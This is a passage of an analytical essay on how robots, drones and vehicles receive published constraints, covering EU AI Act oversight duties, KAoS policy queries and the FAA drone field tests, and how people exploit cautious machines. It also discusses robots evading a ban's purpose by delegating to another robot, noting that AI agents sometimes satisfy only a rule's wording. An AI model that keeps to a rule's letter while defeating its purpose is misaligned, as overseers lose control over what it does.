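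Requirements about recovering from failures were also scarce, with 11 in the first collection and one in the second. One of them, from a US Federal Aviation Administration standard, recommends that early warnings of a failure give people enough time to adjust. By that principle, a notice about cleaning should reach the nurse before the robot leaves the kitchen.

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to a general duty to inform operators, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions that describe the system's capabilities and limitations, and any changes to the system and its performance that the provider had planned when the system was first assessed. The instructions must also cover maintenance, including software updates. They go to the deployer, in this case usually the hospital, which would still have to pass the information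 on to the nurse.

Article 13 therefore mainly covers what people can learn in advance. A provider that planned to let a robot travel faster after its first six months would have to say so in the instructions. But if a ward manager adds a ban at 07:40, the provider did not plan it and the robot's own software has not changed, so Article 13 does not require anyone to announce it.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their relevant capacities and limitations, watch for unexpected behaviour, and intervene or stop them. A nurse can't understand limitations that changed this morning unless somebody has told her about the change, so effective oversight arguably sometimes requires change notices. But the article doesn't mention them, and it lets the oversight measures vary with the risk and the circumstances.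 A provider could argue that a stop button and an up-to-date list of policies are enough.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Many delivery robots may never fall under them, because whether a system is high-risk depends on its purpose and on the product safety laws that cover it. A hospital that wants to be told when those robots' constraints change would have to ask for this in its supplier contract.

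## Robots that plan with published constraints

The fifth premise of the 2006 argument is that a planner will make better plans if it can consult the same constraints that operators read. The premise relies on software being able to check the constraints every time, whereas a nurse may forget to check them before she sends a robot out. Nobody has to notice a message or remember a rule, so the mixed results on displays and change notices do not count against this premise. But the planner still has to receive the right constraints in time, in a form it can apply.

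### From a query to a route

Policy disclosure lets a planner look up the rules before it commits to a plan. For a delivery from a hospital kitchen to a ward, the planner could use it in four steps:

1. It asks which policies apply to this robot, this load and the areas it might cross.
2. It removes forbidden actions from its search, so it never considers a route through a closed corridor.
3. It adds required actions, such as a warning at each doorway, and allows time for them.
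4. It looks up the policies for other robots nearby and uses them to predict where those robots may go.

A guard that only blocks forbidden actions takes effect much later than a planner that consults the rules. The robot sets off for the closed corridor, and the guard stops it at the boundary. The guard is still useful alongside such a planner, because the planner may misapply a rule.

Uszok and colleagues describe three kinds of query that a program can send to a guard in KAoS. The first checks whether the policies allow an action, and the second returns the obligations that come with it. The third takes a partial description of an action and returns the range of values the policies permit. In their example, the program describes a planned radio transmission, and the guard returns the maximum power and the frequencies allowed in that area. A robot's planner could similarly send a query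 about driving down a corridor and receive the maximum speed allowed.

The third kind of query suits planners best because one answer covers many possible actions. A guard takes a few milliseconds to check an action, so at five milliseconds each, a planner that asked separately about 10,000 possible moves would wait 50 seconds. The answers may be incomplete, since KAoS can withhold information that a program is not authorized to see.

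Johnson and colleagues expected disclosure to reduce the number of plans a robot has to search through. A planner that chooses among four moves at each of five steps has 4⁵, or 1,024, possible sequences, and a policy that rules out one move at every step leaves only 3⁵, or 243. But fewer permitted plans don't always make the search faster. Many route planners try the most direct path first, and in an open corridor they find it almost immediately. When a ban blocks that path, the planner has to search more of the building and may take longer to find a route.

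Predicting other robots' movements from their policies is harder, because a ban only rules out places a robot might go. If cleaning robots may not enter area A, the planner can send a delivery through A without allowing for a cleaning robot in the way. But the planner cannot tell from the rules which permitted route a robot will take, since two robots that obey the same rules may still turn in opposite directions at the next corner.

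### Round the landing area

Johnson and colleagues also tested planning with a new constraint in their naval project, in which four robots looked for a clear lane for a landing craft. Once the robots had found a lane, the craft would need a staging area, which the returning robots had to avoid for safety. The researchers imposed this ban during the demonstration, and the robots went around the area on their way back without any change to their own software.

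The demonstration shows that working robots can respond to a constraint that someone publishes during a mission. The size of the benefit is unclear because the paper gives no distances or times and doesn't compare these robots with ones that discovered the ban at the boundary. The paper credits the detour to the policy software but doesn't explain how the robots calculated their routes, so planning ahead may not have been the only reason for it.

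The paper argues that disclosure leads to more efficient plans, but its example comes from a different project, the one in which a separate program let robots into a closed area to deal with a fire. Software consulted the policies there to lift a ban, and no planner used them to find a better route.

### The cost of finding out late

A planner can shorten a robot's trip if it knows about a closed zone before the robot sets out. Suppose the direct route to a ward is 30 metres long but enters a zone that has just closed after 20 metres, and the other route is 44 metres long from the same start. A robot that discovers the closure at the boundary has to return to the start and travels 84 metres in total, compared with 44 if it takes the other route from the beginning.

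| State of the zone | What the planner has | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | The closure, before setting out | 44 m |
| Closed | Nothing until the guard stops the robot at the boundary | 20 + 20 + 44 = 84 m |
| Reopened | An up-to-date copy of the rules | 30 m |
| Reopened | An old copy that still lists the closure | 44 m |

Receiving the closure in advance saves the robot 40 metres, the distance to the boundary and back. At half a metre per second, that is 80 seconds. The saving would be only two metres if the zone began one metre from the start, and it would also shrink if the robot could take another route from near the boundary instead of returning to the start.

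Planning with an old copy of a closure adds 14 metres to the robot's trip, the difference between the two routes. This is much less than the 40 metres added by finding out about a closure late. But a copy can also be too old to include a closure that is in force. If the guard relies on the same copy, nothing stops the robot at the boundary, and it drives 30 metres straight through the closed zone, which would rank as the best trip if distance were the only measure.

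### How a closure reaches a drone

Some deployed systems already publish limits for software to read. For drones, ASTM's *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (2021), known as F3548, sets out how suppliers, the companies that provide traffic services to drone operators, exchange information. It defines a constraint as one or more volumes of airspace with start and end times. A constraint may restrict some or all flights, or only provide information.

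A new constraint reaches a planner in five steps:

1. A person or organisation with the authority to do so creates the constraint through a supplier.
2. The supplier registers the constraint's approximate location and its own contact details with a shared discovery service.
3. The supplier sends the constraint to other suppliers that have flights planned there or a subscription to that airspace. A subscription is a standing request for anything new, changed or deleted in a given volume during a given period.
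4. Those suppliers compare the constraint with their flights and notify the operators or the operators' planning software.
5. The operator or the software changes the flight plan if necessary, and the supplier registers the new version.

The discovery service compares locations only roughly. It always finds a real overlap but sometimes flags a constraint that is only near a flight. The standard also gives every constraint a version number that changes with each modification. A supplier that handles constraints must include the current version numbers when it registers a flight plan, so the system can detect an old copy of a constraint before the drone takes off.

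F3548 requires suppliers to make operators aware of constraints, but not to enforce them. Operators are responsible for complying, so a drone could fly into closed airspace even if every supplier had followed the standard.

Under the standard, suppliers also share the flight plans themselves, so they don't have to predict what other machines will do from their rules. Each plan is a series of airspace volumes with entry and exit times. The volumes are large enough to allow for wind and navigation errors, so only the supplier that created the plan needs to know how precisely that drone can fly. Hospital robots could similarly publish which corridor they plan to use and when.

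### What the field test measured

The FAA's *UTM Field Test (UFT) Final Report* (2023) gives results from trials of the standard in New York, Virginia and Texas. The trials combined real and simulated flights.

| | New York | Virginia and Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints published | 86 | 29 |
| Average delay in notifying the operator of a conflict | 0.8 seconds | 11.3 seconds |
| Delay within which 95% of notifications arrived | 6 seconds | 53 seconds |
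| Longest delay | 20 seconds | 365 seconds |
| Average time to replan because of a constraint | 112 seconds | 156 seconds |

The delays are measured from when a supplier's software detected the conflict, so they exclude the time the constraint took to reach that supplier. Replanning took far longer on average than notifying the operator. A drone flying at 15 metres per second would cover almost 1.7 kilometres in 112 seconds, so a constraint is much more useful to a planner before take-off than during the flight.

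The replanning time for Virginia and Texas is averaged over only three cases. In one of them, the operator had to land the drone first because the software could not replan in flight. The constraints there affected 36 flights, but some of the other flights may not have needed a new plan, since 16 of the 29 constraints were only advisory.

In New York, the four suppliers recorded receiving 23, 41, 44 and 111 constraints. A supplier needs only the constraints near its own flights, so the three lower numbers are not necessarily a problem. But 111 is more than anyone had published, and the FAA recommended further testing to make sure suppliers had consistent information.

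Operators usually had a flight plan accepted on the first attempt. The FAA credited this to the information operators had about other flights and constraints while planning. This result fits the fifth premise well, but every operator had this information, so the trials can't show how many attempts they would have needed without it.

The trials also showed that operators could usually, but not always, rely on each other's shared plans. In Virginia and Texas, 34 of 255 flights unexpectedly departed from their plans, usually because a drone left its planned airspace or flew outside its planned time, or because a supplier's software failed. In New York, 5 of 105 flights did so.

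Commercial use has grown since then. Unmanned Airspace's *Results are in from the first US automated UTM service* (2026) reports that 17 suppliers and operators were taking part in the FAA's programme by January 2026. Two of them, Flytrex and Wing, made about 8,000 deliveries in shared airspace near Dallas in January and February and said there were no airspace conflicts. This is good evidence that companies can exchange flight plans automatically every day, but it is of little help in assessing constraints, because the service the companies described coordinates flights with one another.

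### Rules for the street

Cities publish rules for shared scooters, bicycles and other vehicles through the Mobility Data Specification (MDS), a free and open format. According to POLIS's *Technical Tutorial* (2026), more than 200 providers use it in over 1,200 cities. One of its several interfaces carries policies. The City of San José's *San José Emerging Mobility Action Plan* explains that a city can use this interface to set how many vehicles may operate, where, and how.

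The rules are files that a company's software can read at a web address. *The Policy API*, a guide from the software vendor Vianova, lists instant availability as a benefit and says that rules cannot be changed once published. To replace a rule, a city therefore has to publish a new one, which leaves the old one on record.

F3548 suppliers send new constraints to planners, while companies using MDS have to check for new rules. The MDS specification advises cities to agree with companies beforehand on how often to check and what to do in an emergency. If a company's software checks every ten minutes, a new closure will take five minutes on average to reach it and ten at most, during which a delivery robot travelling at one metre per second could cover 600 metres.

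Vianova claims that publishing rules improves compliance even where a city does not formally enforce them, but it has an interest in saying so. The figure of 1,200 cities covers the whole specification, including the interfaces through which companies report data to cities, so the number that publish policies may be lower. These cities are also limited evidence about robot planning, because a scooter's rider chooses the route. LADOT, the Los Angeles transport department, suggested that cities might later use MDS to manage autonomous cars and drones, whose routes software would plan.

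### Keeping copies up to date

A robot that loses its connection has to plan with whatever copy of the constraints it has. F3548 allows for short gaps in connectivity but doesn't cover places without a persistent connection.

If every copy of a corridor closure includes an end time, the closure expires without another message. But if a corridor is closed for cleaning until 08:30 and the cleaners finish at 08:10, a disconnected robot will keep taking the detour for another 20 minutes.

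Permissions can also expire. For example, a hospital could let a robot use a corridor only if it has checked the rules in the past minute. A robot that had lost its connection would then take the long way round. In the example above, it would travel 14 metres further than necessary if the corridor were open, which is reasonable because the same rule keeps robots out when the corridor is closed. The rule would be a poor choice where the corridor is the only route, because every robot would stop whenever the network failed.

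Requiring current copies can also slow planning. Under F3548, a supplier needs up-to-date information on nearby flights before it can register its own. When several suppliers plan flights in the same airspace at once, each new registration can make the others' information out of date, so they have to check again. *UTM Performance Under Stressing Scenarios* (2025) gives an example in which checking for conflicts took up nearly half of the period considered, not counting the time to work out a route or get the operator's approval. The paper suggests this method may not be appropriate as traffic grows.

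### The same zone in different words

A planner can use a constraint only if it interprets the terms as the author intended. A European standard for drones uses the term "UAS zone" for what ASTM calls a constraint, and the FAA's *UTM ConOps v2* (2022) uses "UAS Volume Restriction". Software can easily translate between these names if they mean exactly the same thing, but an ASTM constraint may be purely informational. If a program translated every constraint as a restriction, drones would avoid airspace that was open to them.

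Small differences in meaning also cause trouble. Two robots could have the same map of area A and the same ban on entering it, but one could measure its position from its centre and the other from its front edge. If each is 60 centimetres long, the first could put 30 centimetres of its body over the line while still reporting that it was outside. A shared vocabulary like the one in KAoS prevents this only if its definition of "enter" specifies which part of the robot must cross the line, and each manufacturer's translation layer follows that definition.

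The FAA's trials used two types of constraint, advisory and restrictive. The report concludes that the standard may need more detailed categories, including constraints that apply only to certain kinds of aircraft, equipment or operation. Without them, the software cannot distinguish a drone that has permission to enter a restricted area from one that does not. ASTM's *Revision of F3548-21 Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* lists priority, negotiation, fairness and permitted conflicts between flights as its key topics, so this gap may remain for some time.

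### Conditions that a robot cannot sense

Some constraints depend on facts that a robot can't detect. A delivery robot in the kitchen can read the rule "No robots in the corridor during cleaning" but can't see whether anyone is cleaning. KAoS can get such facts from separate monitors, but if the hospital has no monitor for cleaning, the planner has to guess whether the rule applies.

The robot can still choose a route based on how likely cleaning is. Suppose the corridor is the 30-metre route from the earlier example, and the robot can recognise cleaners when it reaches the boundary. If *p* is the probability that cleaning is under way, trying the direct route takes an average of 30(1 − *p*) + 84*p* metres, or 30 + 54*p*. The detour always takes 44 metres, so the robot should take it from the start if *p* is above 14/54, or about 26%.

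A planner also needs to know what conditions will be when the robot arrives. An F3548 constraint has fixed start and end times, so software can compare it with a flight's planned time. A ban that lasts "until the floor dries" has no fixed end time. Even a moisture sensor would show only that the floor is wet now, and it may be dry by the time the robot gets there.

Exceptions for emergencies make this harder. If no robot may enter an area "unless there is an emergency", a robot that can't detect a fire will plan a route around the area even when people there need it. A separate program can recognise the fire for the robot, as in the transport security project.

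### Detours that operators don't expect

Better planning can make a robot harder to understand. A robot that stops at a closed corridor gives the nurse a clue to why it stopped. If its planner already accounts for the closure, the robot leaves the kitchen in what looks like the wrong direction, and the nurse may not be able to see the closed corridor. She may think the robot is lost and call it back.

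Several robots planning with the same information can also surprise the operator. If a closure sends four robots down the same narrow detour, they may block one another, even though each has chosen the shortest permitted route. Sharing planned routes, as drone suppliers do, would let the software spread the robots out. But then a robot might take a third route for reasons the operator can't find in the constraints.

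The FAA's trials showed that an operator's display can lag behind the software. Some displays notified the user of a constraint but did not draw it on the map until the user refreshed the page. Others drew it but left the user to work out whether it affected a flight. If planning software had changed the route automatically, an operator with the first kind of display could have seen a drone turn away from airspace that looked open on the map.

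A planner can produce an explanation by planning the trip a second time without the new constraint. With the corridor open, it would find a 30-metre route instead of the 44-metre one, and the robot could display "Taking the long way because the corridor is closed until 08:30" as it leaves the kitchen. If the two plans are the same, the closure hasn't affected the trip, and the nurse doesn't need a message about it.

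## People and machines that exploit published constraints

Publishing constraints could make three kinds of behaviour easier, because each depends on knowing the constraint. The first is planning around a limit, as when a robot takes a detour because a corridor has closed, which is unobjectionable. The second is evasion, in which a robot keeps to the wording of a constraint but defeats its purpose. The third is exploitation, in which a person or machine uses a limit on somebody else to get its own way, as when a pedestrian steps in front of a car because the car has to stop.

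### A second robot goes in

Suppose a ward orders dressings from a storeroom that a policy bars Robot A from entering, and Robot A sends Robot B a request to collect them. Robot A's guard lets the request through because the policy doesn't restrict messages. Robot B's guard lets it enter the storeroom because the ban names only Robot A. The dressings arrive without either robot breaking a policy.

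Whether sending Robot B was a detour or an evasion depends on why the hospital barred Robot A. If Robot A is too heavy for the storeroom floor, sending a lighter robot is a sensible detour. If staff are counting controlled drugs and don't want a robot coming in, Robot B disturbs them just as much, so sending it is an evasion. The request could also be an exploitation if Robot B must accept every request from another robot, because Robot A can then pull it away from a more urgent delivery.

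The delegation is authorised only if Robot B has permission to enter and someone with authority over the ban has agreed to the arrangement, even if the result is harmless. The astronaut likewise had to agree before the first robot could pass on his photograph. The person who agrees must also know about the ban. A nurse who sees "May Robot B collect the dressings?" will probably say yes, but she might not if the message were "Robot A may not enter during the drug count. May Robot B go instead?"

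The hospital could also agree to the arrangement in advance. Johnson and colleagues observed that anyone who has worked with robots has encountered a constraint that needed a "work-around", and they suggested writing the workaround into the policy, along with when it applies. The storeroom policy could allow Robot A to send another robot except during a drug count. Writing down such an exception is safer than expecting a planner to infer it, because AI agents sometimes satisfy only the wording of a rule.

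### Stepping out in front of a careful car

Exploitation is easiest to study on roads, where many people meet the same cautious machines. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory to analyse what happens when a pedestrian and a self-driving car both want to go first. It compares this encounter to chicken, the game where two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses.

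Some illustrative values show how the game works. Say that crossing immediately is worth 1 to a pedestrian, waiting is worth 0, and a collision costs 1,000. If drivers yield 99% of the time and otherwise hit the pedestrian, the expected value of crossing is:

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.01

Even if drivers yield 99.9% of the time, the value of crossing is still just below zero, so the pedestrian should wait. But if a vehicle always yields, crossing is worth 1, and the pedestrian should cross every time. Passengers then lose time because their car always yields. UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* quotes Millard-Ball's comparison of such a ride to "driving down a street filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children".

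This result holds only if pedestrians know which vehicles always yield, a condition Millard-Ball raised himself, according to The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell*. If they can't tell, then with the values above, crossing would be worthwhile only once slightly more than 90% of vehicles always yielded. Today's robotaxis are easy to recognise, however. Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues, in *It's just another car driving*, interviewed 52 people in US cities with driverless cars, and 50 mentioned the sensors as a distinguishing feature.

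Millard-Ball's summary of his argument, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), limits it to places where sight distances and speeds give the car enough distance to brake. A car meant to yield to everyone can still hit someone whose path it fails to predict, as Uber's test car did in Tempe.

Chicken may also be the wrong game. *Interact or counteract?* (De Ceunynck, Pelssers and colleagues, 2022) argued that most road users don't mind giving way very much. They prefer to go first, but would rather let the other go first than end up in a standoff in which neither knows who should move. In this version, called a Leader game, a pedestrian could easily let a cautious car pass just to settle who goes first.

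### How often people take advantage

People can very quickly discover that a machine is cautious and exploit it when they gain from doing so. In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019), people played an online game in which they and a self-driving car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. The car that started closer to the bridge had the right of way. Each person played 20 rounds and earned 13 cents a round, minus a cent for every two seconds they took to cross.

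In one version of the game, the self-driving car always backed off the bridge if the person drove onto it. Players usually needed a few rounds to discover this. Of the 18 people who played this version, 16 took the car's right of way at least once, and all 16 did it again. Only 32% of this group described their own driving as fair. But the game paid people to hurry and nobody could get hurt, so the results are weak evidence of how often people would do the same on a real road.

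On real roads, researchers have found less exploitation than the pedestrian game predicts. De Ceunynck and colleagues analysed weeks of video of automated shuttles in Oslo and found only 21 cases of aggressive or inconsiderate behaviour, a category that included taking advantage of the shuttles' caution. There were too few cases to show whether the behaviour became more common over time. Hulse observed shuttle pods in a shared space in London and found that people crossed boldly at first but became less bold. *Stopping Aside* (Mlynář, Eden and Evéquoz, 2023) describes pedestrians who moved out of a shuttle's way and waited for it to pass.

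The Oslo result is weaker evidence against the pedestrian game than it looks, because pedestrians could not count on the shuttles to yield. The shuttles failed to give way to pedestrians in 26% of encounters at one crossing and 50% at another. De Ceunynck and colleagues suggested that this might explain why so few people took advantage of them.

Robotaxis may offer a better test. In interviews by Nordhoff and colleagues, 10 of the 52 people mentioned taking advantage of driverless cars, for example by cutting in front of them. One said it had become "really fun to play with them". But 19 mentioned being more cautious around them. These self-reports can't establish how often either happens.

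A few people may be enough to cause trouble. The operator of an Oslo shuttle said that one cyclist rode close to it almost every day to make it stop. These incidents aren't in the study's figures because they happened outside the periods it covered.

### Traffic cones in San Francisco

In 2023, an anonymous group of activists called Safe Street Rebel immobilised Waymo and Cruise driverless cars in San Francisco by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. A report in LAist attributed dozens of these incidents to the group over a few months. In July, according to Fortune (2023), the group posted a video with instructions, which included making sure the car was empty. The group called the campaign the "Week of Cone" and timed it to come before state regulators voted on whether to let the companies expand.

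KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis* reported that a car remained stuck until a technician came to reset it. A Mission Local reporter who went out with the group heard that company teams could arrive within ten minutes. According to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Cruise's remote staff worked in Arizona and did not drive the cars. Even an operator there who knew exactly why a car had stopped would have needed someone in San Francisco to remove the cone.

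Unlike a pedestrian in a hurry, the activists wanted a stationary car, because they were protesting against the use of their city as a testing ground. One organiser told NPR, in a report carried by KQED, that they had thought it would be "a funny image that could captivate people". The regulators still gave both companies wider permission that August.

Published rules for the cars don't appear to have played a part. UnderscoreSF quotes a post by the journalist David Zipper that the group had "realized" cones would disable the cars, which suggests that someone worked it out from the cars' behaviour. The group's own publicity then spread the technique. The video disappeared from TikTok, but people kept sharing it on other platforms. A company therefore can't keep a limit secret for long if one person can discover it and show everyone else.

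### What people can learn by watching

The Register (2016), reporting on Millard-Ball's work, likewise said that pedestrians will either know that automated cars yield to them or find out by encountering them. People already learn the habits of human drivers this way. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes residents of Rome crossing calmly through traffic that makes tourists hesitate.

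Limits that rarely apply or have no visible sign are hard to learn by watching robots. A hospital visitor will soon notice that robots stop for people, but is much less likely to discover that a fire alarm lifts the ban on robots in a closed area. A visitor who knew this could misuse it by setting off a false alarm. Nurses also have difficulty learning rare rules by watching, but they need to know them. Operators and would-be exploiters therefore both learn most from publication when a limit is rare or invisible. Keeping common, visible limits secret mostly inconveniences operators.

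### Adapting to a known rule

Computer scientists call the study of how people adapt to a published rule strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury chooses a rule for classifying cases as favourable or unfavourable. The Contestant learns the rule and can change how a case looks, at a cost, before the Jury classifies it. The Jury wants to classify the case correctly as it was before the change.

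The Contestant changes the original case *x* to whichever *y* maximises *f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*), where *f*(*y*) is the benefit of the result and *c*(*x*, *y*) is the cost of the change. Suppose hospital robots deliver an order first if its urgency score is at least 8. Going first is worth 1 to a ward, and each undeserved point the ward adds to the score costs 0.3 in extra paperwork. A ward will add up to three points, at a cost of 0.9, but not four, which would cost 1.2. Orders that deserve only 5, 6 or 7 will therefore go first too.

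The hospital could raise the threshold to 11. An order that deserves 7 would then need four extra points, so its ward wouldn't bother exaggerating. An order that deserves 8 could still reach the threshold with three. The robots would again put the right orders first, but wards would have to exaggerate the scores of orders that deserve 8, 9 or 10 to get the priority they were due. The published rule would also be misleading, because a new nurse who read "11" and scored her orders honestly would lose priority for those orders.

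The hospital could also check some of the scores. If it audited one order in ten and charged a penalty of 10 for exaggerating, a ward would lose an average of 1 per exaggerated order. That would cancel the benefit, so the threshold could stay at 8 and mean what it appears to mean. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) identifies the risk of an audit as the missing lever. Auditing takes staff time, but it keeps the rule readable.

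This calculation is easy because there is only one score and every point costs the same. Hardt and colleagues found efficient ways to learn nearly optimal rules for one natural class of costs. But *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that in general, under a common assumption in computer science, no fast method can always find even a locally optimal rule, meaning one that no small change would improve. A hospital with dozens of interacting policies shouldn't expect to find a set that nobody can exploit.

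### Telling operators more than the public

A hospital could give nurses the full list of the robots' policies and give visitors only a summary. Visitors might learn that robots stop for people and sometimes need the lift. Nurses would also learn how long a blocked robot waits before it turns back, and what triggers an emergency exception. The disclosure service that Johnson and colleagues described was available to any program that wanted to interact with the robots, including outside systems, so the hospital would have to restrict access to it.

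This makes robots less predictable for everyone outside the group. A patient who doesn't know that a robot will turn round after 30 seconds could be standing behind it when it does. Anything people need to know to stay safe near a robot should therefore be public, even if some of them will exploit it.

Selective disclosure also makes the hospital less accountable, because outsiders can't object to rules they haven't seen. The one-second braking delay in Uber's test cars was such a rule. The hospital could show the full list to a reviewer in confidence, but patients would then have to trust the reviewer. The list is also less likely to stay private if the robot has many operators. Selective disclosure works best for details that bystanders don't need and can't discover.

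### Publishing the purpose with the rule

Publishing the reason for a rule helps to prevent evasion. If the ban on Robot A includes the note "staff are counting drugs", a nurse can see that sending Robot B would cause the same problem. KAoS let rule authors record such reasons.

However, a guard can check whether a robot has entered a room much more easily than whether it has defeated a rule's purpose. Somebody has to interpret the purpose, and two nurses may disagree about whether a very quiet robot would disturb the count, which makes the robots less predictable. Operators also become less accountable if they can excuse breaking a rule by claiming to have served its purpose.

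A hospital could limit this problem by letting a constraint's purpose add restrictions on a robot but never remove them. The robot would never do what the wording forbids, and it would need approval before doing anything that the wording allows but the purpose seems to count against. Operators would have to spend some time answering requests, and the approach seems to be untested. It also wouldn't stop exploitation. The activists in San Francisco would probably have kept using their cones even after learning that the cars stopped for safety reasons.

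### Varying the response

A machine is harder to exploit if taking advantage of it has consequences. Cooper and colleagues tested this in a second version of their game. If a player took the car's right of way, the car held the bridge in the next round and moved slowly enough to limit the player's earnings to two cents. Within that limit, the researchers chose the behaviour that cost the car itself least, which they called a Stackelberg punishment. The punishment never involved a collision.

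Of the 31 people who took the car's right of way in this version, 14 never did it again, but 17 did despite the penalty. When the car was always cautious, all 16 people who took its right of way did it again, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.0016). The car also sounded its horn to show that it was retaliating, and the researchers' impression was that people didn't understand its behaviour without this signal.

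The method depends on the car meeting the same person again. In the game, the car punished the player who had pushed in, but the next driver at a real bridge would probably be a stranger. To punish the right person, a car would have to recognise people and record what they had done, which many would find worse than the original problem. A car that blocks a bridge also delays everyone behind it.

Random variation would be worse. With the values in the pedestrian game, a car could deter people from stepping out only by hitting at least one in every 1,001 who did, which no company could defend. The Oslo shuttles' failure to yield may have discouraged exploitation, but it also broke traffic rules. De Ceunynck and colleagues warned that making shuttles faster and more assertive could increase the risk of crashes and of passenger injuries during sudden stops.

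Varied responses also make it harder to know when a robot is at fault. If a robot sometimes yields and sometimes doesn't, a nurse can't tell whether its behavior is intended or caused by a failed sensor, and an investigator can't tell from the policy what the robot should have done. A hospital can avoid most of these problems by keeping the safety response fixed and varying only what follows. For example, a robot could always stop for a person in its way, but call staff if the corridor stayed blocked for a minute. The hospital could publish that rule in full, because people who knew it would have less reason to block the corridor.
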